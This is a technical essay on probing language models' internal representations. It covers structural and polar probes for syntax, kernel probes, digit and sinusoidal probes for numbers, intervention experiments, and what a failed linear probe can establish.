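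Tree distance can differ a lot from distance in the text. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post by one of the method's inventors, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was" but four links away in the tree. "Chef" comes six words before "was" but is only one link away, because it was the chef who had no food. The full set of distances determines the tree, since any two words at distance 1 share a link.

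### What earlier probes had tested

Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced the method in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. They considered it an open question whether networks encode entire parse trees in their word vectors. According to their review, earlier probes had covered parts of the problem. Conneau et al. had predicted the maximum depth of a sentence's tree from a single sentence vector. Tenney et al. had given their probes the structure and had them predict only its labels. Peters et al. had extracted phrase-structure trees, but with a fairly complex probe, which left it unclear how the network stored them.

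None of these results was a claim that parse trees have no linear code. Unlike the Othello case, which began with a published negative result, the syntax case therefore begins with an open question.

### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning's probe learns a single matrix B for all sentences. If h_i and h_j are the activation vectors of words i and j, it predicts their tree distance d(i, j) as

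‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. Training minimises the absolute difference between the two sides, averaged over all pairs of words in a sentence. To get a tree from the predictions, the researcher computes a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance.

Hewitt and Manning used sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed text, and two networks. ELMo is a recurrent network, and BERT is a transformer trained to fill in missing words using the context on both sides. They scored the probes by the percentage of links that were correct, ignoring direction, and by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances:

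| Source of the vectors | Correct links | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None: link each word to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo, word vectors without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| Weighted average of nearby word vectors | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| ELMo, context layer with random weights | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first trained context layer | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |
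| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 |

The fairest comparison is between the trained and random ELMo context layers. They have the same capacity, so the 17-point difference in correct links comes from training. This means the probe had not learned to parse arbitrary word vectors, although it still got 59.8% of links right on the random layer, which shows that a fair amount of tree structure is easy to guess from nearby words. Most of the correct trees from the random layer deviated only slightly from a simple chain.

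Adding rows to B beyond 64 or 128 did not improve the score, although the vectors had 768 or 1,024 dimensions. The syntactic information this probe reads therefore occupies a small part of the activations.

The result also depends on which grammar supplies the trees, because the distance between two words can change with the annotation scheme. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a comparison of Universal Dependencies (UD), a widely used scheme, with a variant called SUD. Probes on BERT and ELMo scored better with UD in most languages. The two schemes differ in which words they treat as heads. In UD, "was" is a dependent of the description that follows it, so "chef" and "was" would be two links apart instead of one.

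### Why the distance has to be squared

Hewitt and Manning found that matching squared distances consistently worked better than matching plain ones, but they could not say why. The paper reports no scores for the plain version. They noted that taking square roots after training changes none of their measurements, because it preserves the order of the distances. The square must therefore matter during training, by changing which B the probe finds.

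Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, offered an explanation. A tree with a centre R and three leaves C₁, C₂ and C₃, such as a verb with three dependents, cannot be placed in Euclidean space of any dimension so that plain distances match those in the tree. In the tree, each leaf is 1 from R and 2 from the other leaves. If the distances matched, the path from C₁ to C₂ through R would have length 1 + 1 = 2, the same as the straight-line distance between them, so R would be their midpoint. By the same argument, R would be the midpoint of C₁ and C₃. C₂ and C₃ would then be the same point, when they should be 2 apart.

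The problem disappears if squared distances have to match instead. With R at the origin and the leaves at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the squared distance from R to each leaf is 1, and between any two leaves it is 1 + 1 = 2.

The same idea works for every tree. Coenen and colleagues give each link its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others, and place the words by starting at the root and moving down:

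f(root) = 0

f(word) = f(head of the word) + e

where e is the vector for the link between the word and its head. To get from one word to another, we follow the links on the path between them. If there are m links, we take m perpendicular steps of length 1, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance is m. A sentence of n words needs n − 1 dimensions. Since random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, a network could come close to this arrangement by adding a random unit vector for each link, without coordinating the links across the sentence.

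Using plain distances distorts the tree but does not destroy it. If each leaf is 1 from the centre, three leaves are farthest apart when spread at 120 degrees, which puts them 1.73 apart instead of 2. Ten leaves can be at most 1.49 apart if every pair is the same distance apart, and the limit for very many leaves is 1.41. Linked words are still closer than unlinked ones, so a spanning tree would still be correct. The failure is as mild as when a researcher probes for distance and the network stores its square.

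BERT follows the ideal arrangement only roughly. Coenen and colleagues measured the average squared length of each kind of link, which should always be 1, and found values from about 1.2 to 2.5. They took these systematic differences as a sign that the vectors carry quantitative information that a traditional parse leaves out.

### Linear storage with a quadratic readout

The structural probe multiplies activations by a matrix, as a linear probe does, but then squares the results and adds them up, so its output contains products of activations.

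A distance probe needs some such product. A strictly linear probe on two words would predict their distance as f(h_i) + g(h_j), where f and g are weighted sums. Every word is at distance 0 from itself, so g must be −f, and the prediction becomes f(h_i) − f(h_j). Swapping the two words reverses the sign of this prediction but should leave the distance unchanged, so the prediction must be 0 for every pair.

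Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, say that a single direction does not naturally capture syntax. In their series of polynomial probes, linear probes have degree 1 and the structural probe has degree 2. On a task about agreement between tokens, using Pythia language models, a degree-2 probe that could multiply two weighted sums scored 16.8 to 20.0 points higher in AUROC than a linear one. Relations between words can therefore require a product even when the target is not tree distance.

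The parse tree can still be stored linearly. In the arrangement with one vector per link, each coordinate of a word records whether a particular link lies between that word and the root. The squared distance between two words is the number of coordinates on which they differ. Ordinary linear probes could read each coordinate if researchers had consistent labels for the links, but the fifth link in one sentence has no counterpart in the next. A probe for pairwise distances doesn't need these labels.

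The definition in Lee and colleagues' survey of the linear representation hypothesis requires Wx + b to predict the label itself, so tree distance does not qualify. But the word's position in the tree space, Bh, is a linear function of the activations, so "a linear embedding with a quadratic readout" describes the finding more accurately than "linear" or "nonlinear". The readout is fixed in advance, so only B is learned from the training data.

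### Adding direction and type

Distance shows which words are linked, but not which is the head or what kind of link it is. To find the head, Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe, with a new B, to predict a word's depth in the tree from the squared length of Bh. The deeper word of a linked pair is the dependent. On layer 16 of BERT-large, this probe identified the root of the sentence 90.1% of the time.

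Depth cannot identify the type of a link, though. "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have the same depth at each position and the same distance between each pair of positions, and "cat" and "mouse" are both one step below the verb in each sentence. To know who chases whom, a reader has to know which link marks the subject.

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* and the paper leave types aside, but the difference h_i − h_j has a direction as well as a length. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), a survey, credits Chi and others (2020) with the suggestion that this difference encodes the grammatical relation. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, built a probe around the idea. Their polar probe learns one matrix with two goals. It keeps the structural probe's distance loss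 and adds a penalty on the angles between links:

(cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²

Here s and s′ are the vector differences within two linked pairs, and t is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 otherwise. The angle penalty therefore favors links that point the same way when they share a type and are perpendicular when they don't. It has ten times the weight of the distance loss.

The probe labels a new link by comparing it with an average vector for each type and choosing the type whose vector is most nearly parallel to it, in either direction. Whether the link points the same way as that vector or the opposite way then determines which word is the head.

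Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on 11,827 English sentences from the web and tested it on 1,869 others. They measured how reliably two links of the same type point in more similar directions than two links of different types, expressed as an AUROC:

| Method | AUROC for link type |
|---|---|
| Polar probe | 0.95 |
| Raw activations | 0.80 |
| Structural probe | 0.74 |
| Polar probe, random weights | 0.50 |

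On the stricter measure, which requires each link to have the right head, dependent and type, the polar probe scored 70.2% on BERT-large, 62.9% on Llama-2-7B and 60.6% on Mistral-7B. Across the layers of Llama-2-7B, its score was about 90% higher than the structural probe's, and it was no worse at finding which words are linked. BERT's lead is unsurprising, because a word's vector in Llama or Mistral cannot depend on later words.

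The 0.80 for raw activations calls for some caution. Diego-Simón and colleagues think it arises because words of the same class, such as verbs, cluster together, and the classes of two words limit how they can be linked. For example, a link between an article and a noun is almost always of one type. Subjects and objects are a harder test because both usually link a noun to a verb. Separate scores for them on sentences like the cat-and-mouse pair would therefore be more informative than an average over all types.

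The probe's two goals also conflict in some sentences. In "a small red car", "small" and "red" both modify "car". If both links have length 1 and point the same way, the two adjectives are at the same point, but their squared distance should be 2. In "the colour of the door of the house", two links of the same type lead from "colour" to "door" to "house". If these links are parallel, the squared distance between "colour" and "house" is 4 instead of 2. The polar arrangement can therefore only approximate the one with perpendicular links. The average scores suggest that the conflict has little effect, but they could hide errors in phrases like these.

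### Nonsense words and long sentences

A probe might rely on meaning instead of grammar, attaching "mouse" to "chases" because mice get chased. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this by replacing words in ordinary sentences with invented ones of the same grammatical category, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". The parse stays the same, so a probe that relies only on syntax should do equally well on the altered sentences.

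They trained two probes on BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa representations of normal text, then tested them on the nonsense sentences. The structural probe and the perceptron probe both predict distances, but the perceptron probe is trained directly on whether the resulting spanning tree is correct. The perceptron probe's score fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, although with BERT it remained 20.4 points ahead of a baseline without context. They compared the structural probe's distance correlation with that of a fixed tree made from the most common links for each sentence length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 for linking each word to the next.

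Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning, and say that the weakness may lie in the probes rather than the networks. Semantic clues help in ordinary text, so a probe trained on it is likely to learn to use them. Training on nonsense sentences would remove these clues, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not have enough invented words to do it. The invented words were also new to the networks, so part of the drop may come from how the networks handle unfamiliar strings.

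They also object that guessing can raise a probe's score a lot, because five words have only 125 possible trees if links have no direction or type, and some of those trees are much more common than others. The polar probe partly answers this objection, since adding directions and the 36 types in their scheme raises the number of possible trees to over a billion.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) points to a different weakness in the structural and polar probes. They missed more links when the words were farther apart in the text, while a word's predictability in context made little difference. In simple sentences with adverbs between subject and verb, a distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 40 percentage points. Links deep in the tree were also harder to detect, and at depth 10 the trained probes did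 no better than raw activations.

The probes also did poorly on sentences such as "The mouse by the cat moves", where the wrong noun is next to the verb. They made more errors when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, which suggests that agreement with the verb had helped them find the subject. Hewitt's blog post had shown that subjects stayed close to their verbs despite intervening nouns, but only in four example sentences, while the 2025 study used about 80,000 generated ones.

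These results need not contradict the nonsense-word test, because a probe can still use the meaning of a surprising word, while an invented word has no meaning to use. Together, the results and the test suggest that a high overall score comes largely from short links between familiar words.

### Kernel and hyperbolic probes

Since squaring is only one choice of function, others might fit better. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the probe's distance with one computed through a kernel, a function that measures similarity as if the vectors had first passed through a nonlinear transformation. This makes the probe more flexible without adding parameters. Their best choice, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, is

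κ(h_i, h_j) = exp(−‖Bh_i − Bh_j‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity fades. They tested it on multilingual BERT:

| Language | Correct links, linear | Correct links, RBF | Correlation, linear | Correlation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4% | 61.0% | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 58.0% | 62.8% | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.9% | 63.1% | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.6% | 71.9% | 0.703 | 0.692 |
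| Tamil | 48.5% | 57.0% | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.9% | 61.7% | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The RBF probe found more links in all six languages, so White and colleagues infer that BERT encodes at least part of syntax nonlinearly. They note that the kernel resembles the formula for BERT's attention, which could explain why the probe does well.

The correlations give a less clear result, as they fell in three languages. White and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the squared RBF distance, 2 − 2κ, which cannot exceed 2 however far apart two words are in the tree. The probe therefore concentrates on near neighbours, which makes it better at predicting links but worse at predicting long distances. This weights the target differently, so a better link score does not by itself show that the network's code is nonlinear.

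It is also unclear whether the linear and RBF probes had the same target. White and colleagues' formula for the linear probe uses unsquared distance, which Hewitt and Manning had found to work less well than squared distance. However, White and colleagues also say that the RBF distance cannot exceed 2, which fits the squared version, since the unsquared one cannot exceed 1.41. If the experiments followed both statements, the RBF probe had an advantage unrelated to nonlinearity. But the formula may be shorthand, since *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* also omits the square from its formula for the structural probe.

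Hyperbolic probes change the space instead of squaring the distance. Hyperbolic space expands so quickly away from any point that trees fit into it with nearly their plain distances. With links 5 units long in a space of standard curvature, the leaves of the three-leaf tree can be 1.94 links apart, compared with 1.73 in flat space. Diego-Simón and colleagues list a hyperbolic probe for BERT, by Chen and others, among the extensions of the structural probe, and think the approach is worth pursuing for their own probe. Coenen and colleagues suggest that squared distances in flat space may be a simpler alternative to hyperbolic geometry.

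### Whether the network uses the tree

The structural and polar probes show what researchers can decode, but *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021) warns that the network may not use that information. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) also points out that the structural probe learns from complete parse trees, rewritten as tables of distances, so one cannot say that it discovers trees without training on them.

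Attention offers some indirect evidence. Coenen and colleagues trained linear classifiers using only the attention weights between two words, collected from every head and layer of BERT-base. The classifiers detected whether two words were linked in the parse tree with 85.8% accuracy, where chance is 50%, and chose among 30 types of link with 71.9% accuracy. They found 95% of links from determiners such as "the", but only 8% of those from adverbial clauses. Attention weights control how information moves between words, so this evidence is closer to how the network works than a probe on the word vectors, but it is still correlational.

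An intervention would change the parse while leaving the words alone. In "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", either the girl or the boy may have the telescope, and the two readings have different trees. A researcher could edit the activations until the structural probe reads one tree or the other, then check whether the model's answer to "Who had the telescope?" changes to match. The gradient of the predicted distance with respect to h_i is

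2BᵀB(h_i − h_j)

so the edit depends on the current vectors of both words, unlike the fixed vectors that flip discs in Othello-GPT. The polar probe suggests an edit closer to those. Its average vectors for "subject" and "object" are fixed, and exchanging them for "cat" and "mouse" should reverse who chases whom in the model's later answers. As a control, an edit of the same size outside the probe's subspace should leave the answers alone.

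### A refinement more than a reversal

Hewitt and Manning moved from plain to squared distance within a single paper, and the plain version worked less well but did not fail. The polar probe then recovered information that the structural probe was not designed to capture. Neither step overturned an earlier claim, but both show how much a probe's success depends on which function of the parse tree it is trained to predict.

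White and colleagues' conclusion that syntax is partly nonlinear is the closest case to a negative result, but they published it after the linear probe had succeeded, and they based it on an RBF probe scoring a few points higher. They also probed only BERT's final layer, while Hewitt and Manning got their best scores from the middle layers. Training both probes on squared distances at a middle layer would show whether the RBF probe still scores higher.

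## Numbers and other properties of entities

The obvious label for a number in a text is its value, but a probe can also be trained to predict its digits in order, such as 3, 4 and 7 for 347. Either label can be computed from the other without knowing anything else about the text, whereas the Othello relabelling required knowing whose turn it was. Linear probes for the value have usually been good at estimating it but bad at recovering it exactly.

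### Close estimates, few exact values

Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, trained linear regressions to predict a number from the vector that a language system assigned to it. They used 80% of the integers in a range for training and the rest for testing. These are the root-mean-square errors:

| Source of the vectors | 0 to 50 | 0 to 999 |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 13.86 | 275.41 |
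| BERT | 3.23 | 64.42 |
| GloVe, fixed word vectors | 3.21 | 23.27 |
| ELMo | 1.20 | 21.53 |

On the larger range, a probe with an error of 23 still accounts for more than 99% of the variation in the values. A probe's predictions can therefore correlate highly with the true values and still have errors that would make any sum wrong. Wallace's group nevertheless concluded that ordinary embeddings contain a surprising amount of information about numbers.

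*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) probed larger models, LLaMA-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B. The inputs were 9,000 addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, and the label was the base-2 logarithm of each number. At every layer, the predictions correlated strongly with the labels, but fewer than half were within 1% of the true number.

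Accuracy within 1% is a demanding standard on this scale. The logarithm covers about 30 units from 10 to 10 billion, and an error of 1% is 0.014 units, or one part in 2,000 of that range. A probe with a typical error of 3.5% would account for more than 99.99% of the variation, but fewer than a quarter of its predictions would be within 1%.

Zhu and colleagues suggested that the imprecision might arise because the models use a stronger, nonlinear code, or because their own representation of numbers is imprecise. A probe with 256 hidden units had no clear advantage over the linear one, so they concluded that the code is linear or nearly linear. Unlike in Othello, the nonlinear probe's results did not indicate that the linear probe was missing something, although later results suggest that the exact value was available, at least for short numbers. To find it, the probe would have had to learn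 how to combine separate digits into a logarithm from about 7,200 training questions.

### From one value to several digits

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes models make. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. If the correct sum was 833, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834, the near misses that noise in a single stored value would produce.

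They then probed Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on numbers up to 2,000, with 1,800 numbers for training and 200 for testing. Their probe places a digit t in base b on a circle:

circle_b(t) = (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))

For each digit, a separate linear map predicts two coordinates from the activations, and the angle they define gives the digit. In base 2,000 the entire number is a single digit, so the same kind of probe can be trained on the number's value.

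In base 10, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over layers 3 onwards. In base 2,000, they were right less than 1% of the time. The probes had the same circular form in both cases, so the main difference was the label.

The number 347 shows how the two labels respond to errors:

| Label | Correct angle | Error in the angle | Number read |
|---|---|---|---|
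| Whole value, base 2,000 | 62.46° | 1° | 353 |
| Any one digit, base 10 | 108°, 144° or 252° | 1° | 347 |
| Units digit | 252° | 20° | 348 |
| Tens digit | 144° | 20° | 357 |
| Hundreds digit | 108° | 20° | 447 |

The digits are 36° apart, so a reading that is off by less than 18° still rounds to the right digit. A larger error changes the digit, and the effect on the number depends on the digit's position. A 20° error shifts the number by 1 in the units place, 10 in the tens place and 100 in the hundreds place.

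This also makes the comparison with base 2,000 somewhat unfair, because neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18° apart and the probe needs far more precision. Other small bases are a better control. In bases 9 and 11, numbers up to 2,000 also have at most four digits, and the tolerance (20° and 16°) is about the same as in base 10. But accuracy in bases other than 10 was typically no higher than 20%, although base 5 did relatively well. So splitting the number into small parts works well only if the parts are decimal digits or something close to them.

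The digits could also have come from the input. Mistral receives one token per digit, so even a network with random weights might preserve some of them. Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 999, and the token for 347 doesn't indicate that the number contains a 4, so the digit code for those numbers must come from training.

Both coordinates of the circles are linear functions of the activations, although Levy and Geva describe the circles as nonlinear representations. Only the final conversion to an angle is nonlinear, like the squaring in the structural probe. Regression onto the digit itself would do much worse, because 9 and 0 are adjacent on the circle but far apart as numbers. The best weighted sum of the two coordinates accounts for only about 63% of the variation in the digit. A linear classifier with ten classes could still identify every digit, by giving each class a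 weight vector that points to its place on the circle. Levy and Geva report that their linear probes showed similar trends but were less effective.

### A different probe for the same value

In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) kept the integer as the label and changed the form of the probe. They studied the input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. These models have one token, and so one embedding, for every integer from 0 to 999.

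That rules out an ordinary classifier with 1,000 classes, which cannot learn weights for a number missing from its training data. Their sinusoidal probe gets around this by building the weights for all numbers from the same waves:

score(n) = (W_out s_n) · (W_in x)

Here x is the embedding and s_n is a fixed list of sines and cosines of n at different frequencies. The probe learns the two matrices and predicts the number with the highest score. For any n, the score is still a weighted sum of the activations. Since all numbers share the two matrices, the probe can also score numbers that were not in its training data.

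Kadlčík's team tested the probe on each number after holding that number out of training, and counted only exact answers as correct. Accuracy was close to perfect for most models, and consistently higher than with linear regressions onto the value or its logarithm. It fell to zero when the team used random vectors or shuffled the embeddings among the numbers, so the probe could not have succeeded on arbitrary labels.

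OLMo 2 32B was an exception. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern, and the sinusoidal probe did poorly on it. But the model gets only 0.05% of additions wrong, so it must represent the numbers well enough to add them. Anyone who concluded from this failed probe that the model represents numbers imprecisely would repeat the earlier mistake.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) followed up in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* by probing later layers on ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking. Most of the sinusoidal probes' accuracies were above 90%, and the lowest were in the first and last layers. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did not transfer well to ordinary text.

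The same study overturned a weaker result from TunedLens, a general tool that translates activations at any layer into predictions of the next token. For numbers that span several tokens, TunedLens could recover at best about 50% of the earlier tokens from the last token's activations, which suggested that those activations retain little about them. A sinusoidal probe recovered the immediately preceding token 99% of the time, though its accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens.

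### Digits, waves and magnitude

A sinusoidal probe and a set of digit probes may be detecting the same information. A wave that repeats every 10 numbers gives the units digit exactly. A wave that repeats every 100 nearly gives the tens digit, but it changes slightly with each number, while the tens digit stays at 4 from 40 to 49 and then jumps to 5.

Levy and Geva's probe could hardly distinguish a network that stores digits from one that stores smooth waves. Fitted to a smooth wave, the probe would place 40 to 49 on an arc centred on the point for 4, so all of them would still round to 4, but 40 and 49 would be within 2° of rounding to the wrong digit. Errors in the tens digit should therefore be most common for numbers ending in 0 or 9 if the network stores waves, and spread evenly if it stores digits.

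*Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that strong waves in a model's number embeddings do not always predict how well a classifier can read remainders, because numbers with the same remainder may also differ in other ways that blur the classes. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had a stronger wave of period 10 than a transformer but separated numbers by their last digit (the remainder after division by 10) far less clearly. In pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, however, probes for the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect.

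Networks must store something about magnitude as well as digits. If the activations contained only one circle for each of the three digits, a linear probe could account for only 63% of the variation in numbers from 0 to 999, with a typical error of about 174. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) did much better on Mistral-7B, the kind of model in which Levy and Geva found digits. Their linear probe for the logarithm had a median error of 2.3% on synthetic prompts.

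The two codes would complement each other. A magnitude reading accurate to 1% narrows 347 to the integers from 344 to 350, and only 347 in that range ends in 7. Failing to read the exact value from magnitude alone would therefore be weak evidence that the network lacks it.

Cacioli (2026) argues in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* that magnitude is the main structure and digits are secondary. He compared the distances between the activations for 26 numbers with the distances between their logarithms. The logarithms accounted for 55–63% of the variation, and the digits for 8–15%. But his digit measure counted a number's digits and ignored which digits they were. Also, 16 of the 17 numbers that were 10 or larger ended in 0, so the test could hardly have detected a circular representation of the units digit.

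Cacioli also describes a conflict that does not seem to exist. He says Zhu's group found that a linear target fitted better than a logarithmic one, but they used a logarithmic target in all their experiments. The word "linearly" in their title refers to the probe.

### Editing one digit

To test whether Llama 3 8B uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts of the form "347 + 0 =" and edited the activations at layer 3. Moving a digit halfway round its circle reverses both coordinates:

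circle₁₀(t + 5) = −circle₁₀(t)

Reversing the tens coordinates should therefore turn 347 into 397, and reversing the hundreds coordinates should turn it into 847. They tried this on every number from 0 to 999:

| Edited digit | Exactly the intended number | Within about one step of the intended digit |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

A random replacement number would give the exact result 0.1% of the time, and an edit along a linear direction for the value did so in less than 1% of cases. The looser measure is most informative for the units digit. For the hundreds digit, it counts any answer within about 100 of the target, and a random number would fall in that range up to a fifth of the time.

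The digit circles thus affect the output, but at least 85% of the edits missed the intended number. Levy and Geva also had to enlarge the reversed components by a factor of 19, the largest at which the model still answered with a number, so the edited activations were probably far from anything the model normally produces. Levy and Geva suggest that the model has other representations of the number or had already moved some of the information before layer 3.

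An experiment by Zhu's group, who argued that models encode a number's value linearly, also suggests that models compute with digits. The group had Mistral-7B, which reads one digit per token, add 5678 and 1234. They then ran it again with 9999 as the first number and copied the activations at a single digit into the original run. Copying them at the last digit changed the answer from 6912 to 6913, as if the first number had become 5679. A linear probe can read the whole value, 9999, from the activations at that position, but the network used only the digit. Because each digit has its own token in this model, the result does not show that the model uses several digits stored in one vector, which Levy and Geva's edits were meant to show.

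The same group added the value probe's direction to the activations at the end of the question. On the best layers, this made the answer larger in 73% of cases, with any increase counted as a success. For 2936 + 3519, for example, the edited model answered 12515 instead of 6455. The direction affects the size of the answer, but adding it does not set the answer to a chosen value.

Kadlčík and colleagues made a smaller intervention on the embeddings of four numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999) that their probe decoded incorrectly in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They adjusted these embeddings until the probe decoded them correctly, and the model's error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The result is only suggestive because it covers just four numbers.

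When a model got a multiplication or division wrong, Štefánik and colleagues moved its activations towards a sinusoidal pattern for the correct answer. This fixed up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors, and they reported the best edit strength for each layer and operation. Because the researchers supplied the answers themselves, the test shows that later layers can read a number from this pattern, but not that the network uses the pattern to work out its own answers.

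### Which of two numbers is larger

Yuchi and colleagues got better results on close numbers by probing for which number was larger instead of for each number's value. They asked seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. When the numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing the logarithms predicted by the value probes was no better than guessing. A linear classifier trained on which number was larger generally did better, and did much better for four of the seven models. Its overall accuracy was between 93.5% and 98.9%.

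The probes' position changed along with the label. The value probes read the activations at the end of each numeral, while the comparison probe read them at the end of the question, when the model could already have compared the numbers. A regression onto log₂(a/b) at that later position was also more accurate than comparing two separate predictions. For three of the models, it did about as well as the classifier, so much of their improvement may come from reading a single quantity at a better position.

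The models made little use of the comparison in their answers. Mistral-7B's classifier was right 96.4% of the time, but the model answered only 50% of the questions correctly. Average accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 91.6% to 94.8% when Yuchi and colleagues also trained the activations to support the classifier. But this training changes what the models learn, so the gain does not show what the original models used.

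The value probes also depended on notation, much as truth probes depend on negation. A probe trained on ordinary decimals accounted for only 56% of the variation when tested on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation accounted for only 34% when tested on decimals. Training on both raised the figure above 99.8%, just as training on both affirmative and negated statements improves truth probes. The activations must therefore contain a direction for magnitude that works for both notations.

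### Learning the target for years and places

Instead of guessing which function of a number or date a network stores, a researcher can have the probe search for it. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, looks for a function f of a property z together with the weights that predict it, by minimising

(f(z) − w·x − b)²

over the training examples. He requires f to have a fixed variance, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect solution, and penalises functions that bend sharply. The probe then looks for further functions uncorrelated with the ones already found. Because f can depend only on z and the test examples are new, this is different from copying labels from the activations.

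Modell applied it to Llama 2-7b, using the release years of 29,503 songs, films and books and the coordinates of 17,381 places in the United States. For the years, the easiest function to read was almost the year itself. For the places, the easiest function was easier to read than either latitude or longitude. Combinations of the functions picked out individual decades and many of the states. Adding the vector for a chosen year to the activations pushed the model's stated release dates towards that year, mainly when Modell edited layers in the first half of the network.

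Neither case reverses an earlier failure, because Gurnee and Tegmark had already found that linear probes can read years and coordinates from language models. The method can also fail to find a missed target. In Othello, it could not find ownership from a disc's colour unless z also included whose turn it was. For numbers, the default penalty on bending is 100 million times larger for a wave of period 10 than for a wave of period 1,000 with the same amplitude. The probe would therefore tend to find magnitude before the last digit, unless the data favoured a very weak penalty.

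### Grading the cases

A reversal requires a published negative claim, and the earlier papers on numbers made only weak ones. Wallace et al. and Zhu et al. both concluded that the networks represent numbers, and Zhu et al. left open why the exact values could not be recovered. Kadlčík et al. present this work more negatively than those papers do, as evidence that learned representations are imprecise.

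| Change | Earlier result | Label | Probe | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole value to digits (Levy and Geva) | Under 1% exact | Changed | Same circular form | Closest to a reversal |
| Regression to sinusoidal probe (Kadlčík and colleagues) | Poor exact accuracy | Same integer | Changed | Better probe, same target |
| TunedLens to sinusoidal probe (Štefánik and colleagues) | At best about 50% | Same tokens | Changed | Better probe, same target |
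| Two values to one comparison (Yuchi and colleagues) | Chance for close numbers | Changed | Linear, but at a later token | Refinement within one study |
| Coordinates to learned functions (Modell) | Already successful | Changed | Linear | No failure to reverse |

Even the digit case is a weaker example of a reversal than Othello. Levy and Geva published the failure to probe for whole values together with the remedy, so nobody had defended the failure as a finding before it was reversed. Their study and Zhu's earlier one both included Mistral 7B, but they differed in the label, the form of the probe, the prompts and the range of numbers. Training digit probes on the activations from Zhu's addition questions, with numbers of up to 10 digits, would make the comparison much cleaner.

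## What a failed probe supports

To show that a network represents a state linearly, a researcher needs one target variable and one set of probe weights that work. To show that it does not, the researcher has to exclude every target that reasonably describes the state, and every set of weights for each target. If Y is the set of reasonable targets and ε is the largest acceptable loss, the two claims are:

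Linear representation: for some y in Y and some W, loss(Wh, y) ≤ ε

No linear representation: for every y in Y and every W, loss(Wh, y) > ε

The weights W are easier to search than the targets Y. For a fixed target, training a linear probe is a convex problem, so one thorough training run with enough data amounts to a search over all W. No such procedure exists for Y, because somebody has to think of each target. The Othello probes of 2022 tested one target.

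Y includes only targets that researchers can translate into the old labels with little computation and without using the activations, which rules out targets that would be cheating.

### Four claims of increasing strength

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| This probe failed | A score on held-out data and a baseline | A mistake in the experiment |
| This variable is not linearly decodable here | Thorough training on enough data, at a named layer and on named inputs | A better-trained linear probe for the same variable |
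| This state has no linear representation | Failures for every reasonable target | One linear probe for one other target |
| The network does not track this state | Failures of nonlinear probes too, and behaviour that does not depend on the state | A decoder or intervention that beats its controls |

The 2022 Othello experiments established the second claim for disc colour, and two later groups confirmed it. Relabelling overturned the third claim, that the representation is "nonlinear in an essential way". Li's group never made the fourth claim, because their nonlinear probe and their edits gave evidence against it.

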